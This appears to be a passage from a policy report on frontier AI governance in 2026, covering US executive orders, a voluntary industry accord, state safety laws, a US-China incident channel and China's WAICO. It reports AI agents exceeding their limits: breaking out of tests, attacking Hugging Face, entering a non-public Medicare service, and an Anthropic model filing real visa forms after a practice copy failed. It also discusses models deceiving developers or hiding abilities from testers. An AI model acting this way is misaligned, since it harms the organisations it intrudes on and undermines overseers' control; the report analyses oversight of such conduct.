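Another section directs the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. This relies on existing criminal law, which does bind developers. But the main computer crime statute generally requires intentional access without authorisation, so it fits a thief who sends an AI agent into a bank's systems much better than a developer whose agent escaped from a test.

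On 5 June Trump also signed a memorandum on AI in the military and intelligence agencies. It calls for systems that are "robust, steerable, controllable", according to the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China* reports that companies need the government's approval to disable or change an AI system that American forces depend on.

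As in China, the word "controllable" does not specify who has control. If a developer discovered that a model in military use was deceiving its operators, the developer would need permission to switch it off. The government has a good reason for this rule, since a company could otherwise disable a weapon during a battle, but the rule could also delay an emergency fix.

### The September accord

On 29 September 2026, after break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models that summer, Trump met technology executives at the White House and announced a voluntary AI safety accord. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), the companies agreed to let independent auditors assess whether their systems work as intended and promised to try to stop their AI from hacking or entering other systems "in unintended ways".

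OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed the accord. Meta had refused to sign Europe's Code of Practice, but its decision to sign the accord is easy to understand because the accord carries no fines and no regulator enforces it. Microsoft and Amazon signed the Code but not the accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) summarises the accord's terms as internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises them more sceptically as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

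On 3 December, the six companies accepted the accord's first deadlines. By the end of the month, each is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies also "will aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by that date, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

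Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline. A company could meet every December target by signing a contract and publishing a plan, before anyone had examined a model.

The Federal Trade Commission might be able to enforce some of these promises indirectly, since it can sue companies that deceive consumers. It could have a case against a company that advertised an audit that never took place, but probably not against one that openly left the accord.

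### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October, Trump set up a task force to coordinate federal AI policy and called it the "Super Intelligence Force", using the term he prefers to "artificial intelligence". Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. Its other members include Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, adds Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

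Stan's *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (2026) shows that the Force has senior members but no statutory authority. Its members can use the powers of their own agencies, but the Force itself cannot fine a developer or order it to hand over a model.

Anthropic asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. The model filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August, and the department processed none of them. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government and disclosed it publicly in October, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026).

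The Force responded that developers must disclose such incidents immediately and quickly remedy any harm. Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026) quotes its warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". The Force had no power to create a legal duty, although its statement sounded like one.

On 15 October the Force adopted its charter and put Michael in charge of designing a process for companies to report breaches and other incidents. The next day, NIST, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency published voluntary practices for handling incidents during the training of advanced models. Unlike TC260's emergency guide, these practices cover models before release.

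The Force also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". The third subject goes beyond the June order. According to Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, the Force has 120 days to answer its main questions, so its deadline is mid-February 2027 if the 120 days began with the charter.

One possible result is an industry body that writes and enforces its own standards. Clayton may allow one, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). The American securities industry has had such a body for decades, and Clayton knows it well from chairing the Securities and Exchange Commission. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to join it, and a federal regulator supervises it under a statute. An AI version without a statute could expel a developer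 that broke its rules but could not stop that developer from building models.

The Force has also urged agencies to limit the liability of companies that report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news item on a software company's website. This could lead companies to report more often, because their lawyers often advise them to say as little as possible. But if the protection covered carelessness as well as honest mistakes, a company could avoid the consequences of a preventable disaster by reporting it promptly.

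### Trump's changing statements

Trump's public statements changed several times during the same period. On 14 September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. Two weeks later he described the accord as "almost like a constitution" and said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was thinking about making the commitments binding.

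In early November Trump told Reuters that he did not mind guardrails, as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg.

Trump's policy changed less than his tone. Every federal step on frontier models between June and December relied on voluntary cooperation. He seems to accept testing and reporting when companies agree to them, but to oppose a regulator that could overrule the companies. If so, the accord is unlikely to become binding under Trump without a much worse incident than those of 2026.

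| Federal measure | Does it bind developers? | Authority | How a successor could undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's order, October 2023 | Yes, a duty to report | Defense Production Act | New order, as Trump did |
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | No | Policy statement | Ignore it |
| Order on state laws, December 2025 | No | President's control of agencies | New order; court rulings would stay |
| CAISI testing | Only as far as they agree | Commerce Department and contracts | End the agreements |
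| Frontier model order, 2 June 2026 | No | President's control of agencies | New order |
| Military AI memorandum, 5 June 2026 | Those that supply the armed forces, through contracts | President's command of the armed forces | New memorandum and new contracts |
| Accord, September 2026 | No | Companies' promises | Drop it; companies can also leave |
| Super Intelligence Force, October 2026 | No | President's control of agencies | Dissolve it |

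### The three state laws

State laws last longer, because a state legislature has to vote to repeal them. California's SB 53 came first, in September 2025. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill a year earlier. New York's RAISE Act followed that December, and lawmakers then amended it to bring it closer to the California law. The two compare as follows:

| Subject | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
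|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10^26 operations | Largely the same |
| Who has the main duties | Developers with annual revenue above $500 million | The same |
| What they must publish | A safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model | A safety framework |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
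| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

New York had already opened registration for these developers by November, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

Both laws are based on the developer's own safety framework. In California, a large developer must explain in its framework how it tests for catastrophic risks, when it would act on them and how it protects its model weights. A catastrophic risk is a danger that one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, for example through help with a biological weapon or a model that evades its developer's control. The state does not set a safety standard or approve models, but it can fine a company that breaks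 its own framework. Promises that used to be voluntary therefore become legal duties once the company publishes them.

SB 53 also covers companies' internal use of their own models, which the Chinese registration system leaves out and the EU Act only arguably covers. Large developers must regularly send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks they see in that use. A company that did not release its most capable model would still have to send these summaries. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers, which gives the state a source of information besides the company's management.

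Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The law takes effect in January 2027, and the audits start in 2028. An auditor could find that a company had skipped a test it promised to run, which a regulator who reads only the published framework might miss.

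The state compute threshold is high enough that many efficient Chinese open models are probably exempt. The trillion-parameter model in the European example used only about a twenty-eighth of that amount. The revenue test also exempts a research company from the main duties if it has billions of dollars from investors but nothing to sell, however capable its models are.

California's fines are low. For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, the European maximum is roughly a thousand times California's maximum for one violation. A frontier developer would probably worry more about bad publicity or a lawsuit from someone it had harmed.

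### Why California did not require a report on the Hugging Face attack

The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face did more than any other incident to bring frontier risk to public attention. California officials said that it did not reach the threshold for a mandatory report under the state's law, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*.

SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

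- someone steals, changes or gains access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

The Hugging Face attack injured nobody, so it could qualify only under the fourth category. That category covers near misses but requires both deception of the developer and evidence of greater catastrophic risk. An agent might meet neither condition if it openly broke into another company's computers because its task seemed to require it. New York's definitions are similar, so its shorter deadline would probably not have helped.

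A high threshold spares the state thousands of reports about chatbots that gave bad advice. But incident reporting is largely meant for learning from small failures before large ones happen, and a law that usually requires reports only after an injury loses much of that benefit.

### Preemption after the midterm elections

The administration returned to preemption in March 2026, when it sent Congress a legislative framework that would override "burdensome" state AI laws. Congress did not pass it. AI companies were preparing for a Democratic Congress even before the November elections, as Gold (2026) reported in *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington*. The Democrats won and will take control in January 2027.

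By contrast, none of the three serious frontier AI bills now under discussion would preempt stronger state laws, according to a comparison by Hashim and colleagues in early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

- The **FRONTIER Act**, from the Democratic representative Lori Trahan, is the least prescriptive. It sets no binding federal safety standards and relies on independent organisations for checks.
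- The **MONITOR Act**, from the Democratic senator Adam Schiff, would require a licence before a company could release an advanced model. It also relies on independent organisations.
- The **SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft with one Republican and two Democratic sponsors, would put government evaluators inside companies to test models before any use, internal or public. It would also hold developers liable when their models harm outsiders without being told to.

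The SAFE draft also covers AI that helps build better AI. CAISI could limit how fast a company's models improve and require a certain amount of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think these powers would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once, but most other measures would start only after 18 months. If Congress passed the bill in July 2027, those measures would take effect in January 2029, when Trump's term ends.

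Trump could veto any of these bills, and Congress would need two-thirds of both houses to override him. Democrats can block the administration's version of preemption. The state laws will therefore most likely stay in force for the next two years, unless a court strikes one down. A compromise that exchanged preemption for a strong federal standard is possible, but none of the three bills offers one.

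### The case for voluntary measures

The administration's best argument is speed. The June order came about two months after Anthropic announced Mythos. The companies are due to hire auditors three months after signing the accord, whereas the audits in Illinois do not start until 2028. A statute written in 2023 would probably have missed some of the problems of 2026, such as agents that break out of tests.

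Competition with China is the administration's other main reason for caution. In the ChinaFile discussion, the editors cite Stanford University's 2026 AI Index for the view that American companies have only a narrow lead. If that lead is a few months, a 90-day review of every new model could use up much of it. This is a reasonable objection to long reviews, but it hardly applies to incident reports, which do not delay a release. China also makes its own companies wait for approval before they offer a chatbot to the public. Hogue-Spears told CPO Magazine that ignoring the needs that regulation serves could become a competitive disadvantage.

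A single national rule would be simpler than fifty state ones. A developer that had an incident in 2027 might have to report it to California within 15 days and to New York within 72 hours. But the states have copied much of each other's laws, so the extra cost of complying is modest so far, and a company can prepare for the shorter deadline. The case for a national rule will become stronger if more states pass laws that conflict. It also depends on what the national rule contains, since preempting state laws without creating a federal duty would leave developers with fewer obligations than they have now.

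Voluntary rules can also become stricter in practice. Kelly, another industry commentator in CPO Magazine, said they "gain teeth" when customers, insurers, auditors and regulators start to expect them. For example, a hospital might refuse to buy an AI agent from a company with no external audit. This pressure works best on companies that sell to cautious customers and less well on a developer that mainly uses its models for its own research.

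### The case for a federal duty

Critics object that the current president or a later one could reverse everything the administration has done. Trump ended the 2023 reporting duty in a day. Companies can also abandon their commitments, as Anthropic did when it dropped its promise to pause development.

The record of incidents also supports the critics. GovAI found that the public learned about the recent cases from independent researchers, government evaluators, companies that chose to disclose them and companies that AI agents had attacked, but not from mandatory reports. Anthropic's disclosure of the visa applications shows that voluntary reporting can work. But nobody knows how many incidents other developers have kept to themselves, and companies with damaging incidents have the least reason to disclose them.

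Public opinion is on the critics' side. In a September 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll reported by The Straits Times, 73 per cent of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm to society, and 55 per cent thought it would be good to slow AI development. But the companies have other ways to influence policy. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna Brockman, together gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump. This does not prove that money shaped the accord, but it makes it harder to trust a system in which the White House and the companies negotiate the rules in private.

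A federal statute would last longer than an executive order, but it could still leave incidents unreported. GovAI argues that existing regimes do not reliably get incidents reported, independently investigated or used to improve safety across the industry. If Congress copied California's definition of an incident, developers would have a permanent federal duty to report, but they would still not have to disclose another attack like the Hugging Face one.

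## The U.S.-China AI dialogue and incident channel

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a line for warning each other about AI incidents, along with a regular dialogue on AI. They had not promised a working mechanism in any earlier agreement with each other on AI safety. But neither government has said publicly what counts as an incident, who would answer the line or what should happen after a warning.

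### From Geneva to Washington

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI risks in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI and the Chinese about American restrictions, and the two sides issued no joint statement. That November, Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* credits the Geneva talks with that agreement, but notes that the two governments did not formally discuss AI risks again for two years.

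Donald Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. China's foreign ministry announced afterwards that the two presidents had agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, but it gave no agenda. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks would aim to stop powerful models from spreading to "non-state actors", a term that covers terrorists and criminal gangs. That aim is hard to reconcile with Beijing's support for open-weight models.

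Bessent expected the talks to start within four to eight weeks, but they took about four months to begin. Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese commentators claimed Washington wanted to talk because it feared it was losing the AI race. Bessent himself warned in early September that "nothing else would matter" if China won that race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*).

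The first round took place that month, during trade talks in the United States. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes China's commerce ministry, which placed the round "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism". The dialogue therefore began among officials who also negotiate tariffs and soybean purchases. These officials meet often and have the attention of both presidents, but a trade dispute could easily delay AI safety talks.

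Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, which ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). Each government instead published its own list of results. The Chinese list, *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026), puts AI seventh.

### Two versions of the September agreement

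ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts on AI, which are only three sentences each:

| Point | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agree on its "establishment" |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
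| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | A "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | The same, for "AI incidents" |

The texts are close enough to show that officials negotiated the wording together. The most visible difference is the term for AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", but the Chinese text keeps the ordinary term.

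Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a future AI far more capable than any person. An American official who understood the word that way might not report an accident with today's models. Trump uses the word for AI in general, so the two governments probably mean the same thing, but a warning system should not depend on that assumption.

Neither text limits the channel to serious incidents, sets a deadline for warnings or gives an opening date. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

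### The November agenda and the Shenzhen meeting

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent gave the fullest account of what Washington wanted. He expected the two countries to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep "human judgment firmly in command". He also described a direct channel through which each country would promptly report serious incidents involving its own models. Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) summarises the Treasury's text of the speech.

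In May his main aim was to stop models from spreading to non-state actors, but that aim does not appear in these accounts of the speech. He may have dropped it because China was unlikely to restrict open models at America's request, or he may have left it out because the speech was short.

Xinhua's report on the event, *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China* (Shi and Liu, 2026), mentions the dialogue and its general purpose, but not model testing or the incident channel. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that China's public summary of the September agreement did not list Bessent's topics either, so it is safer to treat them as an American agenda than a joint one.

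Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and accounts of the meeting differ. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump told NBC the two had agreed it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026) reports that Xi called for more coordination on AI's security risks and for AI to remain under human control, and that Trump asked for more cooperation on "super intelligence", farm products and energy.

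The next day, Bessent announced a more specific agreement, that people should always take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That would extend the 2024 agreement well beyond nuclear weapons. But in the same interview he described the agreement as covering only a "major military operation". Under that narrower description, a general could approve a bombing campaign and let software choose each target, which the broader one would rule out. Xinhua's report does not mention a military agreement.

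It is unclear whether officials also held the separate round promised for November. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes reported that the governments had not announced a date for it. Xinhua's report and Bessent's interview do not mention it, though officials may have talked without publicity or counted the presidents' conversation as the exchange. The accounts of the Shenzhen meeting also do not mention any progress on the incident channel. The presidents' next chance to discuss the channel is at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

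### What a working channel needs

A line between two governments is technically simple. The harder work is to agree in advance on how to use it:

| Requirement | Question to settle | What the governments have said in public |
|---|---|---|
| Shared definition | Which events are AI incidents? | Only Bessent's phrase about incidents involving a country's own models |
| Alert threshold | How serious must an incident be? | Bessent said "serious", without criteria |
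| Staffed contact | Which office answers, at any hour? | Nothing |
| Verification | How can the other side check a warning? | Nothing |
| Agreed response | What does each side do in the first hours? | Nothing |

The two countries define AI incidents differently. TC260's emergency guide puts AI misinformation that threatens national security at its highest level, while the American state laws cover deaths, huge financial losses and models that escape control. Under a definition like TC260's, Washington might have to warn Beijing that an American chatbot was spreading rumours about the Communist Party, which no American government would accept. A workable shared definition would probably cover only what both sides fear, such as an AI agent that breaks into foreign computers or the theft of a dangerous model's weights.

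Limiting the channel to each country's own models would also leave a gap. Suppose criminals in Brazil download a Chinese open-weight model, remove its safeguards and use it to attack the port of Los Angeles. The port's operators would discover the attack first. The Chinese government would probably not know about it, and might deny that the altered model was still Chinese. The channel would be more useful if either government could also ask the other for help with an incident it had discovered itself.

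A case from June 2026 shows how hard it would be to set a threshold. OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had entered non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service during an internal training exercise. The company found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. If the service had been Chinese, an engineer in California might have considered this a minor fault, while an official in Beijing might have seen an American AI inside a government health system and suspected espionage. A good threshold would therefore consider both the damage and what the other side might believe was happening.

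The contact has to be available around the clock, because in winter 6 p.m. on Friday in Washington is 7 a.m. on Saturday in Beijing. It must also be able to reach people who understand the technology and people who can order a company to shut a system down. The U.S. Treasury and China's commerce ministry have led the talks, but neither is an obvious choice for this job.

Verification matters because a country that had launched a deliberate cyberattack could use the channel to call it an accident. The country reporting the incident could give the times of the intrusion and the internet addresses the AI agent had used, and the other country could compare them with its own network records. A match would confirm that the agent had been there without revealing how the model works, but it would not prove that the intrusion was accidental.

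The sender of a notice might promise to stop the agent and report every few hours, while the receiver might hold off retaliation as long as the damage was not getting worse. In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article summarised by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argues that the United States and China lack shared criteria for giving notice and a common understanding of how to respond. One side could therefore mistake a technical failure for an attack.

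### A hotline that went unanswered

In 2008, the American and Chinese defence ministries agreed to set up a telephone link. On 4 February 2023, an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had drifted across the United States. Within hours, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe, over a crisis line. Wei declined, and China's defence ministry later said the Americans' conduct had not created a proper atmosphere for a conversation.

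The equipment worked, but the Chinese refused to use the line, largely because relations were bad, which was also why the Americans wanted to use it. The same could easily happen if a future incident occurred during a dispute over Taiwan or chips.

However, a duty officer could read a written AI warning without a minister's permission, whereas Austin wanted a conversation, which Wei had to agree to. Berkowitz notes that some have compared the new channel to the Cold War's "red telephone". The actual hotline between Washington and Moscow began in 1963 as a teleprinter link for written messages, and operators tested it every hour. Regular tests would also help the AI channel by quickly showing whether anyone was on duty. Kelly and colleagues similarly argue that the two governments need a habit of talking before the first AI crisis.

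The new channel might also overlap with a military one. In September, the two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. If an escaped AI agent got into a naval base's computers, officials might not know which channel to use, and messages on one could contradict messages on the other.

### Will secrecy leave the channel empty?

Some people doubt that states would share much through even a well-designed channel. They argue that a useful warning requires candour about what a model did and how, and that states which treat AI as a national security matter do not allow such candour. If they are right, a state becomes less able to cooperate as it tightens its control over AI.

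The first premise is truer of some warnings than others. A warning such as "Block these twenty addresses until Monday" could save a hospital's network and reveals almost nothing about the model. A warning that a new type of model can hide its abilities from testers would be far more valuable in the long run, but the sender would have to describe its own tests and probably admit that it had such a model.

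The second premise has good support on the Chinese side. China's State Secrets Law covers science and technology as well as defence. China's 2021 rules on software vulnerabilities forbid people to share information about unpublished flaws with foreign organisations other than the product's maker. If a Chinese company's agent broke into an American bank through an unpublished flaw in the bank's software, the company could tell the software's maker about the flaw but probably not the bank.

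Export controls could be another obstacle. Two Chinese ministries have proposed controls on 23 AI-related technologies, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). The ministries said the controls were meant to address the risk of AI technology escaping control or spreading improperly, and would still allow normal international exchanges. Such rules would probably allow a short warning but might restrict a detailed account of how a model got past its safeguards.

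The United States has similar obstacles. Its intelligence agencies keep some software flaws secret so that they can use them, and the NSA's tests of models' hacking abilities are classified. An American official might therefore know why an escaped model was dangerous but be unable to tell China.

A government can still decide to send a warning itself under these rules. The rules' main effect is that engineers cannot send one directly, and that people whose job is to protect secrets get a say in every message. That would slow the channel down and encourage vague wording.

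Rivalry may discourage candour even more than the law does. In the interview where he described the military agreement, Bessent called Chinese models "dangerous" and said they were being used in cyberattacks. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, Washington had again tightened its controls on advanced chips. A Chinese official who reported an escaped model could expect American politicians to cite the escape as a reason for more controls.

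The channel may still be useful in a crisis, though it is less likely to help the two countries learn from each other's mistakes. If a Chinese AI agent were visibly damaging the American power grid, silence would be very risky for Beijing, because Washington might mistake the accident for an attack and retaliate. Both sides would then have good reason to use the channel. They would have much less reason to report a near miss that nobody outside the laboratory had noticed, although such reports would help engineers elsewhere prevent the next accident.

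### Does central control help Beijing cooperate?

One reply to the argument about secrecy is that strong state control also has advantages. Beijing can order a company to stop a service, demand its records and send one official message abroad. Chinese companies already have to report many cybersecurity incidents to officials within hours. No federal law requires an American developer to report an escaped model, so Washington might learn of an escape from the news and be unable to warn Beijing in time. The U.S. government may have too little control over developers for the channel to work well.

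The reply is more convincing about how quickly China could act than about how quickly it would communicate. China's internet regulator, industry ministry and security services could each have part of the information and disagree about what to tell foreigners. A local official who had approved a faulty service might also delay reporting the problem. Even a unified government position does not guarantee a useful answer, since Beijing was also unified when it refused Austin's call in 2023.

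### The case for starting small

Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, suggests that cooperation might start with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information. Chan also warns that distrust could hinder even this, according to EconoTimes.

Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University took a similar position in May. As AI Safety in China summarises it, Xiao considers a sweeping agreement unrealistic and prefers work on narrow problems where both countries clearly share the risk. Xiao's suggestions include comparing methods of safety evaluation, running joint or parallel exercises and agreeing on terms. Like LaRoche, Xiao worries that one country could mistake a malfunctioning AI for a deliberate attack.

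Cai Cuihong of Fudan University would attach conditions, including that both sides share incident reports and test methods. Cai says that China would not accept rules "defined unilaterally by the US" and warns against using AI security as an excuse to restrict open-source models, cloud services or scientific exchange. These conditions would rule out much of what Bessent said in May that he wanted.

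Some tests are much easier to share than others. If American engineers had a good way to check whether an agent will accept an order to stop, they could give the method to Chinese engineers without disclosing any model's results, and both countries would be safer if Chinese agents stopped when told to. A test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon is harder to share because a good set of questions and answers might itself help someone make one.

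If they start small, the two governments could spend years on definitions while the models improve every few months. But an exercise could show officials within a day whether they have the same idea of a serious incident. Each side would take the same imaginary accident and write down whom it would call and what it would say, and then the two sides would compare answers.

### How much weight to give Chinese warnings

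Hopes for a larger agreement depend partly on how one interprets Chinese statements about AI risk. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, wants an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence. It sees these statements as a sign that Beijing might be willing to negotiate one.

A fair amount of evidence supports this view. Former vice foreign minister Fu Ying called for cooperation on catastrophic AI risks at the Munich Security Conference in February 2026. In May, the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank with ties to the Ministry of State Security, warned that loss of control over AI could cause nuclear, biological and financial crises. It argued that only China and the United States could bring the rest of the world into an effective system of governance. Xi's remarks in Shanghai and Shenzhen also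 support this view.

Sceptics can reply that these statements don't commit China to anything. A call for cooperation makes a government look responsible and can support Beijing's complaints about American chip controls. Beijing's hostile reaction to Anthropic's call for a slowdown suggests China would refuse any limit that kept its companies behind American ones.

The sceptics have the better case on a halt, since none of these Chinese statements proposes one. MIRI's reading is more plausible for smaller steps that would not set either country back in the race. The incident channel is the obvious place to test that reading, because Beijing could name an office to answer the line without slowing down Chinese companies. Washington could do the same, but neither government has publicly named an office so far.

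## The World AI Cooperation Organization and its rivals

China has also founded an international AI organisation, which the United States has not joined. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, according to China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025). On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to set up the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). The NPC Standing Committee ratified the agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Most of WAICO's planned work concerns access to AI, training and common standards. WAICO has no specific task on frontier risk, such as passing on warnings or testing models.

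### The founding agreement

Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, goes through the agreement article by article. Its main provisions are these:

| Subject | Provision |
|---|---|
| Purposes (Art. 2) | Human-centred AI for all; cooperation in a fair and non-discriminatory environment; wider access to AI; joint action on AI risks |
| Functions (Art. 3) | Matching supply and demand among members; training; aligning strategies, rules and technical standards; joint research and open source; governance in step with the UN; work with other organisations |
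| Scope (Art. 3) | Civilian AI only |
| Organs (Arts. 5–6) | A Council, which makes the decisions, and a Secretariat |
| Voting (Art. 7) | Consensus or, if that fails, two-thirds of the members present and voting; two-thirds of all members make a quorum |
| Funding (Art. 9) | Annual dues; approved contributions from governments, companies and individuals; income from projects |
| Membership (Art. 10) | Open to every state, with the Council's approval |
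| Entry into force (Art. 15) | After three ratifications |
| Withdrawal (Art. 17) | At least one year's notice |
| Seat | Shanghai |

According to Magliveras, China has no veto. If all 38 founding members ratified, 26 would make a quorum, and 18 of those could outvote the other eight, which could in theory include China.

WAICO needs only three ratifications to start work, which gives early members more influence. China was the first country to ratify. With three members, two would make a quorum, and Magliveras warns that WAICO could then amount to a bilateral arrangement. The Council also has to adopt financial regulations and, presumably, its own rules of procedure. If Laos and Belarus ratified in January and nobody else did until summer, they and China could adopt both before the other 35 had a vote.

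Members' dues will follow the classes used by the Universal Postal Union, the UN's postal agency, which include a special class for the least developed countries. WAICO may also accept money from companies, some of which may hope to sell AI to its members. The Council must approve such contributions, and they must not distort the organisation's purposes.

### Who joined WAICO

The first 29 signatories included Russia, Brazil, South Africa, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan, Kenya and Serbia. Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam signed on 30 and 31 July, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV. By 9 November, the foreign ministry counted 38 founding members, Xinhua reported.

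*WAICO emerges* (Hárs, 2026) lists the main absentees at the launch: the United States, every EU country, Japan, South Korea, Australia, New Zealand and India. India belongs to BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, along with China, Russia, Brazil and South Africa. Hárs suggests that India stayed out partly because its rival Pakistan had joined and partly because India looks to European law as a model.

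Ten of Africa's 55 states signed at first, which Hárs finds surprisingly few given China's influence there. Later signatures brought the number to at least 13. Hárs thinks Kenya and Ethiopia had little choice because they owe China so much for infrastructure. That explanation is doubtful, since many other African countries also owe China money but did not sign.

Kazakhstan's reasons are better documented. Its AI ministry expected membership to provide access to good practice and training, and to narrow the technological gap. Elgeldina's *Kazakhstan May Become Founding Member of New International AI Organization* reports that the ministry foresaw no negative social, economic or legal consequences. The ministry therefore probably did not expect WAICO to restrict Kazakhstan's companies.

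Kazakhstan also joined the AI Opportunity Partnership, a statement signed in Washington that covers chips, critical minerals, data centres and "pro-innovation regulation". The same minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, signed both this statement and the WAICO agreement (Government of Kazakhstan, *Kazakhstan Joins the AI Opportunity Partnership*; China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement*, 2026). Joining WAICO therefore does not require a country to choose China over the United States.

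### Could WAICO help with frontier risk?

WAICO's members have agreed to "collectively address" AI risks, but none of the functions Magliveras describes involves incident reports, inspections or joint tests. An earlier proposal on the international law blog Völkerrechtsblog would have given WAICO authority to harmonise safety standards and to monitor. Under the signed version, WAICO can align standards only as far as its members agree.

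China's plans so far have more to do with development. In November the foreign ministry said that WAICO would focus on practical cooperation and training for the Global South (the poorer countries of Asia, Africa and Latin America). *From Shanghai to the World* (2026), by CISS, a research centre at Tsinghua University, mentions 5,000 AI training places for developing countries. Xi also promised a system that uses AI to warn of bad weather.

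The Council can create subsidiary bodies, so members could add a safety programme later without a new treaty. If an AI agent running on a Chinese open-weight model started deleting patient records at a Kenyan hospital, Kenyan officials might not know whom to call in China, or whether hospitals in Tanzania had the same problem. A list of contacts and a shared record of faults would cost little and help both countries.

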